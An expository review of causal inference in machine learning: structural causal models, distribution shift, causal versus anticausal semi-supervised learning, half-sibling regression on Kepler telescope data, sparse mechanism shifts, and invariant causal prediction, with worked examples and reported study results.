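# Causal Inference in Machine Learning since "Elements of Causal Inference"

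## Causal models, interventions and changing environments

Causal inference is the study of how to represent causal relations mathematically, learn them from data, and predict what will happen when someone changes part of a system. Machine learning has mostly dealt with the narrower task of finding patterns in data and using them to predict more data of the same kind. But new data are often of a different kind. When a hospital buys a different scanner, or a bank starts lending in a new country, patterns that held in the old records can stop holding.

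*Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) proposed causality as the right tool for this problem. It argued that some of the deepest open problems in machine learning are easiest to understand by starting from the causal structure behind the data rather than from a probability distribution alone. Researchers have since tried to turn this idea into methods that fix problems caused by the assumptions of ordinary training, with mixed results.

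### Ordinary training

Take n examples, each a pair of features x (a patient's measurements, say) and a target y (the severity of a disease). The task is to find a function f that predicts y from x. A loss function scores each prediction; the usual one for numerical targets is the squared error, (y − f(x))². What one wants is a low risk, meaning a low expected loss on a new example:

R(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²]

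This expectation can't be computed because the distribution of X and Y is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, therefore replaces it with the average loss over the training examples and picks the function with the lowest average from a chosen class. If the data come from several hospitals or years, ERM pools them.

A function with low error on its training examples can still have high error on new ones. Statistical learning theory shows that if the class of functions is not too rich for the number of examples, then with high probability the risk (expected error on new examples) of every function in the class is at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. *From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) presents the classic version of this bound and stresses its main assumption, that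 the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example, past or future, is an independent draw from the same distribution.

The guarantee no longer holds without that premise. Their example is a vision system that recognises cows well but misses a cow standing on a beach, because beaches and cows rarely appeared together in the training pictures. Grass helped to predict "cow" in training but doesn't help here. Such an association is called a spurious correlation: it is useful in the training data but liable to vanish or reverse elsewhere. The beach picture is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data.

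Engineers often avoid the problem by deliberately making their data i.i.d., for instance by collecting a training set that closely matches the intended use. But acting on a prediction can be enough to violate the i.i.d. assumption. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) gives the example of a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. The recommendation is silly because owning a laptop makes people want the rucksack. The statistics of the sales records don't reveal this causal direction, because the two purchases are equally informative about each other.

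### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) puts the arrow back. For variables X₁, …, X_d it consists of one assignment per variable,

X_j := f_j(PA_j, N_j),

where PA_j are the causal parents of X_j, its direct causes among the other variables, and N_j is a noise term that stands for everything else with a bearing on X_j. The noise terms are independent of one another. The symbol := works as it does in a computer program: compute the right-hand side, then store the result on the left. Each assignment, or equivalently the conditional distribution of X_j given its parents, is a mechanism. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which for present purposes has no cycles.

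To generate data from an SCM, one draws the noise terms and then computes each variable after its causes. Every SCM therefore implies a joint distribution, but the distribution does not determine the SCM, and this is the central difficulty of the field. Peters and colleagues illustrate it with handwritten digits. In one set-up, an experimenter gives a writer a list of labels and the writer draws the matching images. In another, the writer chooses a digit, draws it and notes down the label. The two set-ups can produce the same distribution of images and labels, but changing a label on the experimenter's list changes the image, while changing the writer's note does not. The causal graph is not identifiable here, meaning that even unlimited data from this distribution would not determine it without further assumptions.

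An intervention changes one or more mechanisms from outside and leaves the others as they were. The simplest kind sets a variable to a constant, as in do(X := 3). Other kinds add an offset, change the noise, or make a variable depend on new variables. To get the distribution under an intervention, researchers replace the old assignment with the new one and recompute.

A toy genetics example in the same book shows how intervening differs from observing. Two genes, A and B, have the same strong correlation with some trait. If either gene's activity is about 6, the trait probably lies between 12 and 16, and making this prediction doesn't require knowing what causes the trait. If a biologist deletes gene A, setting its activity to 0, the trait drops because A is one of its causes. Deleting gene B has no effect on the trait, because the two are correlated only through a third gene, C, which influences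 both. If nobody has measured C, it is a hidden confounder, which is an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones.

Hidden confounders have also misled researchers in practice. A 1999 study found that children who slept with a night light were more often short-sighted, and someone filed a patent based on this finding. Two follow-up studies traced the association to short-sighted parents, who were more likely to leave a light on and to have short-sighted children.

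### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other. A causal graph implies a list of such independences, and three small patterns are enough to work them out.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, and in a fork, X ← Z → Y, X and Y are generally dependent but become independent given Z. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent but generally become dependent given their common effect Z, or given something further downstream of it. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who sees wet grass and learns that it has not rained will suspect the sprinkler.

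The general rule, d-separation, applies these patterns along every path between two variables. A set S blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in S. If S blocks all the paths, the two variables are independent given S. (The reverse inference, from an independence in the data to a blocked path in the graph, takes an extra assumption called faithfulness, since two causal effects can happen to cancel.)

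An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, state or year, whose data follow one distribution. We can add a variable E to the graph to record which environment an example comes from, with an arrow from E to each variable whose mechanism differs between environments. If there is no arrow from E to the target Y, the causal parents of Y block every path between E and Y, so the conditional distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every environment.

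*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) calls the proof trivial and credits the insight to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. This result makes the target's parents a natural basis for an invariant predictor. Such a predictor uses features for which the target's conditional distribution, given those features, is the same in every environment considered. Other sets of features may also have this property, and searching for them in data is a separate problem.

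### Kinds of shift

Bühlmann distinguishes the environments we have observed from the much larger set we might encounter. For example, the data might cover ten countries out of all those in the world, or the economy up to today but not its future states. What can go wrong when we move from the observed environments to new ones depends on which part of the joint distribution changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the distribution of the target given the features stays the same. For example, a clinic starts to see older patients, but the risk for a patient of a given age and habits is the same as before. Under label shift, the distribution of the target changes while the distribution of the features given the target stays the same, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Under concept shift, the distribution of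 the target given the features changes, so the same measurements now require a different prediction.

These categories overlap. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If a tenth of patients are sick, a positive result means a 50% chance of disease; if half are sick, it means 90%. The test has not changed, so this is label shift, but anyone predicting disease from the test result needs a new rule.

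Causal structure helps predict which kind of distribution shift to expect. If the features are the target's causal parents and the target's mechanism stays the same across environments, the result is covariate shift. If the features are effects of the target and only the target's frequency changes, the result is label shift. Most real feature sets mix causes and effects, so a single change can be harmless for predictions based on some features and severely damage predictions based on others.

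### A two-feature example

The smallest case that shows this has one cause and one effect. Let X₁, N and M be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y := X₁ + N
X₂ := Y + M + s.

For example, X₁ could be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a disease, and X₂ a laboratory reading of that severity. Then s is an offset in the laboratory's instrument, and s = 0 in the training hospital.

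A linear predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂ then misses Y by (1 − a − b)·X₁ + (1 − b)·N − b·M, so its expected squared error is

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b².

The error is smallest at a = b = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. With enough data, ERM over linear functions will find this predictor. If the noise is Gaussian, no nonlinear function does better. The causal predictor uses only the parent, and its prediction for Y is X₁. This prediction is off by N, so its error is 1, twice as large.

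When both predictors are applied at a hospital with a different instrument, the causal predictor's error is still N. The other predictor's error is 0.5·N − 0.5·M − 0.5·s, so its expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.25·s².

| Offset s | Error of 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | Error of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 |

The causal predictor has the lower error only when s² exceeds 2, which means an offset larger than about 1.41 in either direction, or roughly four fifths of the standard deviation of X₂ in the training data. If s varies at random from hospital to hospital, the same threshold applies to the average of s². A shift in a non-causal feature therefore makes the causal predictor the better choice only if the shift adds more error than the feature removed in training.

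Peters and colleagues use the same graph with a less noisy effect, where M has variance 0.1. For a general variance v, the same calculation gives a training error of v/(1 + v) and a crossover at s² = 1 + v. With v = 0.1, the best training predictor has an error of only 0.09, against 1 for the causal one, but the crossover is lower, at s² = 1.1. The predictor gives a less noisy effect a larger weight, so an offset of the same size adds more error.

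The effect on prediction error also depends on where the change occurs. If patients at the new hospital have higher exposure, X₁, neither predictor's error changes. If the mechanism of Y changes, so that Y := X₁ + N + c, the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + c². The other predictor's error rises only to 0.5 + 0.25·c², because the laboratory reading lets it account for half of the shift. The causal predictor is then worse for every value of c.

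In the terms of the previous section, the instrument's offset is a concept shift for a model that predicts Y from both features, since the same X₁ and X₂ now go with a different Y. There is no shift for a model that uses only X₁, because the joint distribution of X₁ and Y is unchanged.

### When the causal predictor is safest

The example is an instance of a general result. Suppose that the data include all the causal parents of Y, that the mechanism of Y is the same in every environment, and that interventions may change the features in any way. Then predicting Y by its average given its parents, f(x) = E[Y | parents of Y], minimises the worst-case error, which is the largest expected squared error over all the environments. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) describe this result as well known in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*.

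For any rival predictor and any environment, some intervention keeps the joint distribution of the parents the same and replaces every other feature with pure noise. Those other features then carry no information about Y, so the rival can at best equal the causal predictor. The causal predictor's error is the same in both environments because it depends only on the parents and on the mechanism of Y. The rival's worst-case error across environments is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's. In the two-feature example, any nonzero weight b on X₂ adds b²·s² to the error, so the error has no limit if s has none.

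Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version of this result that is not stated in terms of causes. If the conditional distribution of Y given a set of features is invariant, predicting Y from that set minimises the worst-case error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution. The causal parents of Y are one example of such a set.

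Even the safest choice can have an error that varies between environments. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) points out that the error is constant if the noise in Y is additive, because it then equals the noise variance in every environment. Otherwise, an environment can shift the parents to values for which Y is harder to predict.

The result needs each of its conditions. If the shifts are bounded, another predictor may have a smaller worst-case error than the causal one. In the example, with offsets between −1 and 1, the ordinary predictor's worst error is 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. If there is a hidden confounder, interventions on the features can change the distribution of Y given the features, which is what a predictor relies on, even if they don't change the distribution of Y given both the features and the confounder.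 Christiansen and colleagues work out for which classes of interventions the causal function remains optimal despite hidden confounding.

The assumption that every feature is open to intervention is also strong, and dropping it changes which features to use for prediction. Kühne and colleagues study an insurer whose customers respond to its pricing formula. Customers can repaint a car or install safety features, but they cannot change some other variables. An effect of Y that they cannot change, and that is not downstream of an effect they can change, is a stable source of information and worth keeping. What the paper calls the stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, these stable effects, and the other parents of those effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket is at least as accurate in every environment as predicting from the parents of Y alone. In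 the two-feature example, with a laboratory instrument that nobody can alter, the stable blanket contains X₂ and the error stays at 0.5.

Even the stable blanket does not always have the lowest worst-case error. In one counterexample, Y is a fair coin flip and X₁ is a copy of it. An opponent controls a second effect of Y, which can switch on an error that flips X₁ with probability p, where p is less than one half. The stable blanket is empty because X₁ is downstream of a variable the opponent controls, so the prediction is always 50% and the squared error is 0.25. A predictor that uses X₁ has a squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if p is 0.1. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) similarly concludes that the full set of stable features is not always the most robust, and proposes estimating the worst-case error of each subset instead.

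The condition that the mechanism of Y stays the same is the hardest to check. Training data from several environments can show whether a set of features has been invariant so far, but not whether it will be invariant in the next environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, and add that in their view nothing substantial can be proved about unseen environments without such an assumption.

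### The programme of 2017

*Elements of Causal Inference* is mainly a textbook on causal models and how to learn them. Peters and colleagues admit that it is biased towards the two-variable problem, which they describe as perhaps both the most fundamental and the least realistic. Two of the book's ten chapters, the fifth and the eighth, cover the links to machine learning.

Chapter 5 still considers only two variables. It predicts that in semi-supervised learning, where a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, the unlabelled examples should help mainly in anticausal prediction (predicting a cause from its effects). This prediction is based on a principle of independent mechanisms, which also leads to advice about covariate shift. If the features cause the target and their distribution has changed, the chapter recommends keeping the old prediction rule for lack of a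 better one. If the features are effects of the target, the change in their distribution may be a sign that the rule has changed too.

Chapter 8 turns to many variables and begins with half-sibling regression, a method for removing noise. The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of about 150,000 stars to detect the slight periodic dimming that a passing planet causes, but the instrument added disturbances that affected many stars at once. The stars are light-years apart and don't influence one another, so whatever the other stars' measurements X can predict about one star's measurement Y must come from the telescope. Subtracting this prediction gives Y − E[Y | X] as an estimate of the true signal. Up to a constant, this estimate is never worse on average than the raw measurement, and it recovers the signal exactly if the disturbance is additive and the other stars' measurements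 determine it completely.

Causal models are also connected to episodic reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a series of actions, collects a reward and starts again. One can estimate how well a new strategy would do from records of an old one by weighting each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new strategy divided by their probability under the old. These weights can vary greatly, but causal knowledge can reduce the variation. In online advertising, for example, a search engine sets a numerical threshold that determines how many advertisements appear above the results, usually between none and four. Users see the advertisements but not the threshold, so the weights can use the probabilities of the number shown instead of those of the threshold, which makes them vary much less.

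The chapter closes with domain adaptation, the problem of applying a predictor learned in some environments to another. It proposes assuming that some subset of the features is invariant across all environments, including the new one, and choosing the subset that predicts best among those that pass a test of invariance on the available data.

Peters and colleagues wrote that their section on reinforcement learning does not prove that the field benefits from causality, and they did not claim "major improvements" from the link to domain adaptation in its current form. In the preface, they warned that much of the theory assumes unlimited data, that computational methods for causality were "still in their infancy", and that learning causal structure from data was feasible only in rather limited situations. They did not promise that the algorithms would work on a reader's own problems.

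## Independent mechanisms and the direction of prediction

The book's advice about unlabelled data and shifting inputs rests on one assumption, the principle of independent mechanisms. As Peters and colleagues put it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other".

Their example is the altitude A and average temperature T of a country's cities. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint density:

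p(a, t) = p(a) · p(t | a) = p(t) · p(a | t)

The factorizations p(a)p(t | a) and p(t)p(a | t) are both correct, but only the first follows the causal direction, from altitude a to temperature t. Raising the ground under a city would cool it, while heating the city would not lift it. Austrians and Swiss may have built their cities at different altitudes, so p(a) can differ between the two countries. The atmosphere works the same way in both, so the same p(t | a) can apply to both, although p(a | t) will generally differ.

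The principle makes two claims here. First, p(a) can change while p(t | a) stays the same, and a change in one is no evidence of a change in the other. Second, even in a single country where nothing changes, the distribution of altitudes gives no information about how altitude affects temperature. Both claims are consistent with altitude and temperature being statistically dependent, as they clearly are.

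The second claim has a formal version that uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. In this version, the shortest description of the joint distribution is, up to a constant, a description of the cause's distribution followed by a separate description of the mechanism. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so empirical tests use substitutes.

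In the reverse direction, the two pieces usually share information. Suppose the effect is a smooth increasing function of the cause, with no noise. Where the function is flat, a wide range of causes leads to nearly the same effect, so the effects bunch together. The inverse function, from effect to cause, is steep at those same values. Someone who sees only the effects can therefore guess where the inverse is steep, unless the causes happen to be spread out in a way that exactly cancels the bunching, a coincidence the principle rules out.

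Some systems violate the principle. Design or evolution may have tuned the mechanisms to one another, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher who knows the class will also adapt the questions to the pupils, so the questions contain information about how the pupils answer.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) works out what the principle implies for prediction. Prediction is causal if the inputs cause the target, as in predicting a protein from the messenger RNA that the cell translates into it. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because the target, the digit the writer intended, causes the image.

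In semi-supervised learning, the learner wants P(Y | X), but the unlabelled inputs only give information about P(X). In the causal case, let a parameter α determine the distribution of the inputs and β the mechanism:

p(x, y) = p(x; α) · p(y | x; β)

An unlabelled input has probability p(x; α), and β doesn't appear in it. If the learner's prior beliefs about α and β are independent, no number of unlabelled inputs will change its beliefs about β. In the anticausal case α describes the target and β the mechanism that produces the inputs, so an unlabelled input has probability

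p(x) = Σ_y p(y; α) · p(x | y; β).

Both parameters appear here, and together they determine P(Y | X) through Bayes' rule.

For example, let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X be Y plus a little Gaussian noise. A histogram of unlabelled inputs has two humps, whose positions, widths and sizes determine almost the whole prediction rule. A few labels are enough to show which hump belongs to which value of Y. This works only if the humps correspond to the two labels, which the principle does not guarantee, so unlabelled data can help in anticausal problems but will not always do so.

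*On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) derives how fast the excess error over the best possible predictor shrinks, given m labelled examples from one environment and n unlabelled examples from another. In causal learning, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, provided that P(Y | X) is the same in both environments, and the unlabelled data do not help. In anticausal learning, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The analysis makes the strong assumption that the learner already knows the causal direction and the parametric families of the distributions.

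The book's advice to keep the old prediction rule when the inputs cause the target is based on the same asymmetry. In that case, a change in the input distribution is not evidence that the mechanism has changed, though it may have. Even if P(Y | X) is unchanged, the fitted model may need revising, because training on limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

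In the anticausal case, suppose the share of examples with Y = 1 falls from a half to a tenth. The second hump shrinks, and the probability that Y = 1 at an input of 0.5, halfway between the humps, falls from 50% to 10%. To correct the predictions, one can keep P(X | Y), estimate the new P(Y) from the sizes of the humps, and apply Bayes' rule again. This correction is wrong if P(X | Y) changed instead, and telling the two cases apart from inputs alone requires further assumptions about the noise.

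### Tests on published results

In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues took the data sets from three earlier comparisons of semi-supervised and supervised learning and sorted them by causal direction, without running new experiments. They labelled a data set "anticausal/confounded" if at least one feature was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it.

The first comparison covered eight benchmark data sets with 100 labelled examples each. Unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded data sets but did not help significantly on the only causal one. The second comparison covered 26 data sets and tested self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled examples itself and then trains on them. Self-training did not significantly reduce the error on the three causal data sets, but it helped on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.

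The third comparison, of 31 regression data sets, gave the clearest result. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.0156, the smallest p-value the two-sided test can produce with seven data sets), while the nine causal ones showed little improvement (p = 0.6523). The causal result is less conclusive, because a test on nine data sets would be likely to miss a small benefit. Across all three comparisons, the claim that unlabelled data don't help in causal problems rests on at most 13 data sets. The researchers also sorted the data sets into causal and anticausal subjectively, although they sorted the regression data before the analysis.

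Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, applied the test to language tasks. They treated whatever people produced first as the cause. Summarising an article is causal, because the article came before the summary, and judging the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the writer's opinion came before the text. Translation can be either, depending on which text is the original.

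Jin and colleagues first tested the principle itself on six sets of translated sentences whose original language was known. They approximated Kolmogorov complexity by the number of bits that neural networks needed to encode the data. Encoding the original first and then the translation should take fewer bits than the reverse, and it did in five of the six sets. For English texts translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse order. The exception was French translated into English, where encoding the original first took 759 kilobits and the reverse took 703. They had no accepted way to test whether such differences are significant.

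In a second experiment, they encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and added noise to whichever text, original or encrypted, was the effect. Unlabelled data raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale of 0 to 100, by 1.84 and 4.05 points in the two causal tasks and by about 38 points in both anticausal tasks. Part of this gap may come from the method, which used the unlabelled data to train the network to remove noise from text. The anticausal tasks are similar to that training because they involve recovering a clean cause from a noisy effect.

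Their survey of published results is the broadest test so far:

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain from unlabelled data | 0.04 (55 results, standard deviation 4.23) | 1.70 (50 results, standard deviation 2.05) |
| Mean gain from domain adaptation | 5.18 (22 results, standard deviation 6.57) | 1.26 (11 results, standard deviation 1.79) |

Both differences are in the direction the principle predicts, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.023. But the gains on causal tasks vary by several points in either direction, so causal direction is a weak predictor of the result on any one task. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. For example, sentiment analysis outputs one of a few labels, while summarisation and parsing output whole structures. Jin and colleagues warn of selection bias and of unequal research effort across tasks.

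### When unlabelled inputs help anyway

Even if the principle holds exactly, unlabelled inputs can reduce the error in a causal problem. Peters and colleagues give an example, to which numbers are added here. Suppose X takes four values with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The target is 1 at one of these values, each equally likely, and 0 at the others, and the learner has to guess which value it is. Guessing a value with probability p gives an expected error of 0.25 + 0.5p, which is 0.45 for the most common value and 0.30 for the rarest. Unlabelled inputs contain no information about where the target is 1, but the learner can use them to find the rarest value, where a wrong guess adds the least error.

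Unlabelled inputs can also help when the true function lies outside the class that the learner can choose from. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on where the inputs lie, and unlabelled inputs show where that is. So the 2012 prediction holds for learning P(Y | X) itself, but not always for the error of the learned predictor. This is a serious qualification because most practical models are simplifications.

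Other exceptions involve further variables. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) confirms that extra observations of the cause don't help to learn the mechanism, and shows that they may slow learning down. But they can help if the learner also has unlabelled observations of something that Y causes. If a data set contains both causes and effects of the target, the effects may still form clusters that match the target's values among examples with the same causes. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explores this idea. A hidden confounder can also create a link between P(X) and P(Y | X).

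### Half-sibling regression

Half-sibling regression, the book's method for cleaning up data from the Kepler telescope, depends less on such details because the causal structure is hardly in doubt. The graph is Q → Y ← N → X, where Q is a star's true brightness, Y is the measurement of that star, N is the state of the telescope, and X is the measurements of other stars. X and Y are half-siblings because they share the parent N, while Q is a parent of Y alone.

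The method predicts Y from X and subtracts the prediction. This is safe only if X has no information about Q, and the graph guarantees that: the only path between them runs through Y, which is a collider. The prediction can then only pick up the telescope's contribution. If the telescope's effect is additive, so that Y = Q + f(N), then E[Y | X] = E[Q] + E[f(N) | X] and the result is

Y − E[Y | X] = (Q − E[Q]) + (f(N) − E[f(N) | X]).

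The first bracket is the true signal up to a constant. The second is the part of the telescope's effect that can't be predicted from the other stars, and it shrinks as their number grows. Suppose that f(N) = N, that N has variance 1, that each other star's measurement is N plus independent variation of variance 1, and that everything is Gaussian. With d other stars, the variance of the error is then 1/(1 + d), which is 0.5 with one star and 0.01 with 99.

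Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015) applied this to data from the Kepler telescope in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*. A planet like Earth dims its star by less than one part in 10,000 for less than half a day each year, and shifts in the telescope's aim of about a hundredth of a pixel cause errors at least as large as the precision needed to detect this. For each pixel of a target star, they fitted a linear regression on 4,000 pixels from about 150 other stars. The stars were about as bright as the target and on the same chip, but at least 20 pixels away so that its stray light could not reach them. To remove the target star's own slow variation, they added its past and future measurements as inputs, leaving out those within nine hours of the measurement being predicted to avoid erasing a planet's transit.

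On 1,000 stars, the method left less noise overall than NASA's own software, which used much more astronomical knowledge. The method also removed some real signal, because when another star happens to vary in step with the target, the regression subtracts the shared variation as if it were instrument error. It is very unlikely to remove a transit this way, because transits are so rare.

After Kepler lost two of its reaction wheels, its aim became less steady and the errors grew. A search that combined half-sibling regression with a model of transits found 36 candidate planets in the data from this period, and astronomers later validated 21 of them, according to Schölkopf. Astronomers have since used half-sibling regression on data from a newer telescope, TESS. *The unpopular Package* (2021) notes that the method removes much of the shared error in those data, but not all of it.

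This is a clear practical success, but only partly because of causal theory. Researchers in other fields had used similar corrections without causal language, and the 2015 paper does not claim that the basic trick is original. The causal graph adds a rule for choosing the predictors and an explanation of when the subtraction is safe.

### Do real changes affect few mechanisms?

Under the independence principle, one mechanism can change without the others, but the principle does not specify how many change at once. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, added the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that changes between environments tend to affect only a few mechanisms. If so, a model built from causal modules would need only a few of them updated in a new environment. They present the hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but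 independence alone does not imply it. If every mechanism changed independently with a probability of 90%, most would usually change at once.

If the hypothesis holds, it helps to find the causal direction, which is the one with fewer changes. In the earlier example, a medical test is right for 90% of patients, sick or healthy, and the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 50%. In the causal direction, from disease to test result, only the frequency of the disease changes. In the reverse direction, two things change, because the share of positive results rises from 18% to 50% and a positive result comes to mean a higher chance of disease.

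*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves this for two variables and turns it into a method for larger graphs. For each candidate graph, the method counts how many mechanisms differ between each pair of environments, and it prefers the graph with the lowest total. The true graph always has the lowest total, barring exact cancellations and hidden confounding within an environment. With enough environments, almost certainly no other graph that implies the same conditional independences has a total as low. For this theorem, each mechanism's probability of changing only has to stay away from 0 and 1, so the changes need not be sparse.

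In simulations the method recovered more arrows as the number of environments grew, and did worse when changes were very rare or very common. Its one test on real data used measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows agreed with the network that biologists accept, and the literature is ambiguous about the rest. But the simulations were built with the kind of change the method assumes, and the protein study started from part of the accepted network. Neither test measured how often changes outside the laboratory are sparse. Perry and colleagues call sparsity "a *hypothesis* regarding causal systems, not a fact" and say it is not easy to verify. Whether changes are sparse also depends on the choice of variables, since leaving out many causes can make every mechanism appear to change.

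However, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) argue in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* that many real shifts consist of numerous small random changes to every part of a distribution. They compared gene activity across 44 human tissues, using 1,000 random pairs of genes, and found that the pairs' covariances lined up closely for some tissues. Their model predicts this pattern, and they know of no earlier model of distribution shift that does. The pattern doesn't rule out a sparse causal explanation, since nobody has listed the mechanisms involved.

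Psychology experiments repeated at many sites raise a related doubt about whether changes are independent. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education and similar traits was not enough to predict one site's results from another's, so the distribution of outcomes given these traits had also shifted. On a standardised scale, however, this second shift was often no larger than the shift in the traits. The shift in the traits was therefore a guide to the size of the second shift, which it should not be if the mechanisms change independently. This does not directly contradict the principle, because traits like age and education are not all the causes of a participant's answers, so the distribution of answers given these traits is not strictly a mechanism. The pattern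 may also be particular to studies whose organisers try to keep everything the same. The researchers do not expect it to hold if, say, one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people.

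## Testing for invariant predictors

As long as no environment changes the mechanism of Y, the causal parents of Y are an invariant set. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this fact in reverse. They searched data from several environments for invariant sets of features and inferred the parents from what those sets have in common. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), starts from a significance level α, such as 0.05, and has three steps:

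1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject this hypothesis at level α.
3. Output the features that appear in every subset kept.

For linear models, a quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

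### The guarantee

With probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only causal parents of Y. The true set of parents is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test keeps it, the output can't contain any feature outside it, because the output is the intersection of the sets the test keeps.

This argument depends only on the test of the true set, so ICP needs no correction for multiple testing, even if it runs thousands of tests. Wrongly keeping another set can only remove features from the output.

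The guarantee needs four assumptions:

- No environment changes the mechanism of Y, including the distribution of its noise.
- The noise in Y is independent of the observed parents, which rules out hidden confounders between them and Y. A hidden parent does no harm if it is unrelated to the observed parents and no environment changes it, because it then acts as extra noise.
- The test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. For the standard tests, this means that Y depends linearly on its parents and has Gaussian noise.
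- The grouping of the data into environments does not depend on Y or on effects of Y.

The user doesn't need to know the causal graph or which variables each environment shifts, and faithfulness is not required either.

The environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues took data on 4,739 American pupils and asked what causes someone to complete a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into those who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college and those who lived further away, since a later degree cannot influence where a pupil lived while at school. ICP kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes. At 90% confidence, only two attributes had a clear effect: the pupil's test score, and whether the father lacked a college degree. This is plausible, but there was no known answer to check it against.

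### Why the output is often empty

In the two-feature example, exposure to a pollutant (X₁) causes the severity of a disease (Y), which causes a laboratory reading (X₂). With unlimited data, the result of ICP depends on what differs between the hospitals:

| Subset | Only X₂ shifts | Only X₁ shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | kept | rejected | rejected |
| {X₁} | kept | kept | kept |
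| {X₂} | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| {X₁, X₂} | rejected | kept | rejected |
| Output | empty | {X₁} | {X₁} |

If only the laboratory's instrument differs, severity has the same distribution in every hospital, so ICP keeps the empty set and its output is empty whichever other sets pass. X₁ is a cause, but if the noise is Gaussian, the data don't justify calling it one, because a system in which severity influences exposure could have produced exactly the same data.

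If only exposure differs, severity differs too, and ICP rejects the empty set. It also rejects {X₂} because, when average exposure is m, the best prediction of Y from X₂ alone is (2/3)·X₂ + m/3, which changes with m. The sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, and their intersection is {X₁}.

The last column has an exception. If average exposure rises by exactly twice the instrument's offset, the two shifts cancel and {X₂} also passes. Since {X₁} and {X₂} have no member in common, the output is empty, so the method misses a true cause but does not report a false one.

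*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes the general pattern. If the environments differ enough to rule out every set that lacks a parent of Y or contains an effect of Y, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no direct or indirect effects. There are usually many such sets, and the set of parents is the smallest. If the environments don't rule out some set that lacks a parent, the output omits that parent.

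For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues proved that ICP can recover all the parents of Y if each variable other than Y has an environment in which it alone is intervened on. Fewer interventions are often enough, and in some graphs a single intervention on the right parent will do. In 100 simulated settings, ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, while the rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 of the settings, and LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

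### Cost

A set of p features has 2^p subsets, or about a thousand for 10 features, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The search can stop early if the subsets kept so far have no feature in common, because the result is then empty. Otherwise it has to go through every subset.

One remedy is to assume that Y has at most k parents, which reduces the number of tests to roughly p^k. Another is to select a small group of candidate features first, for instance with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. If this step keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

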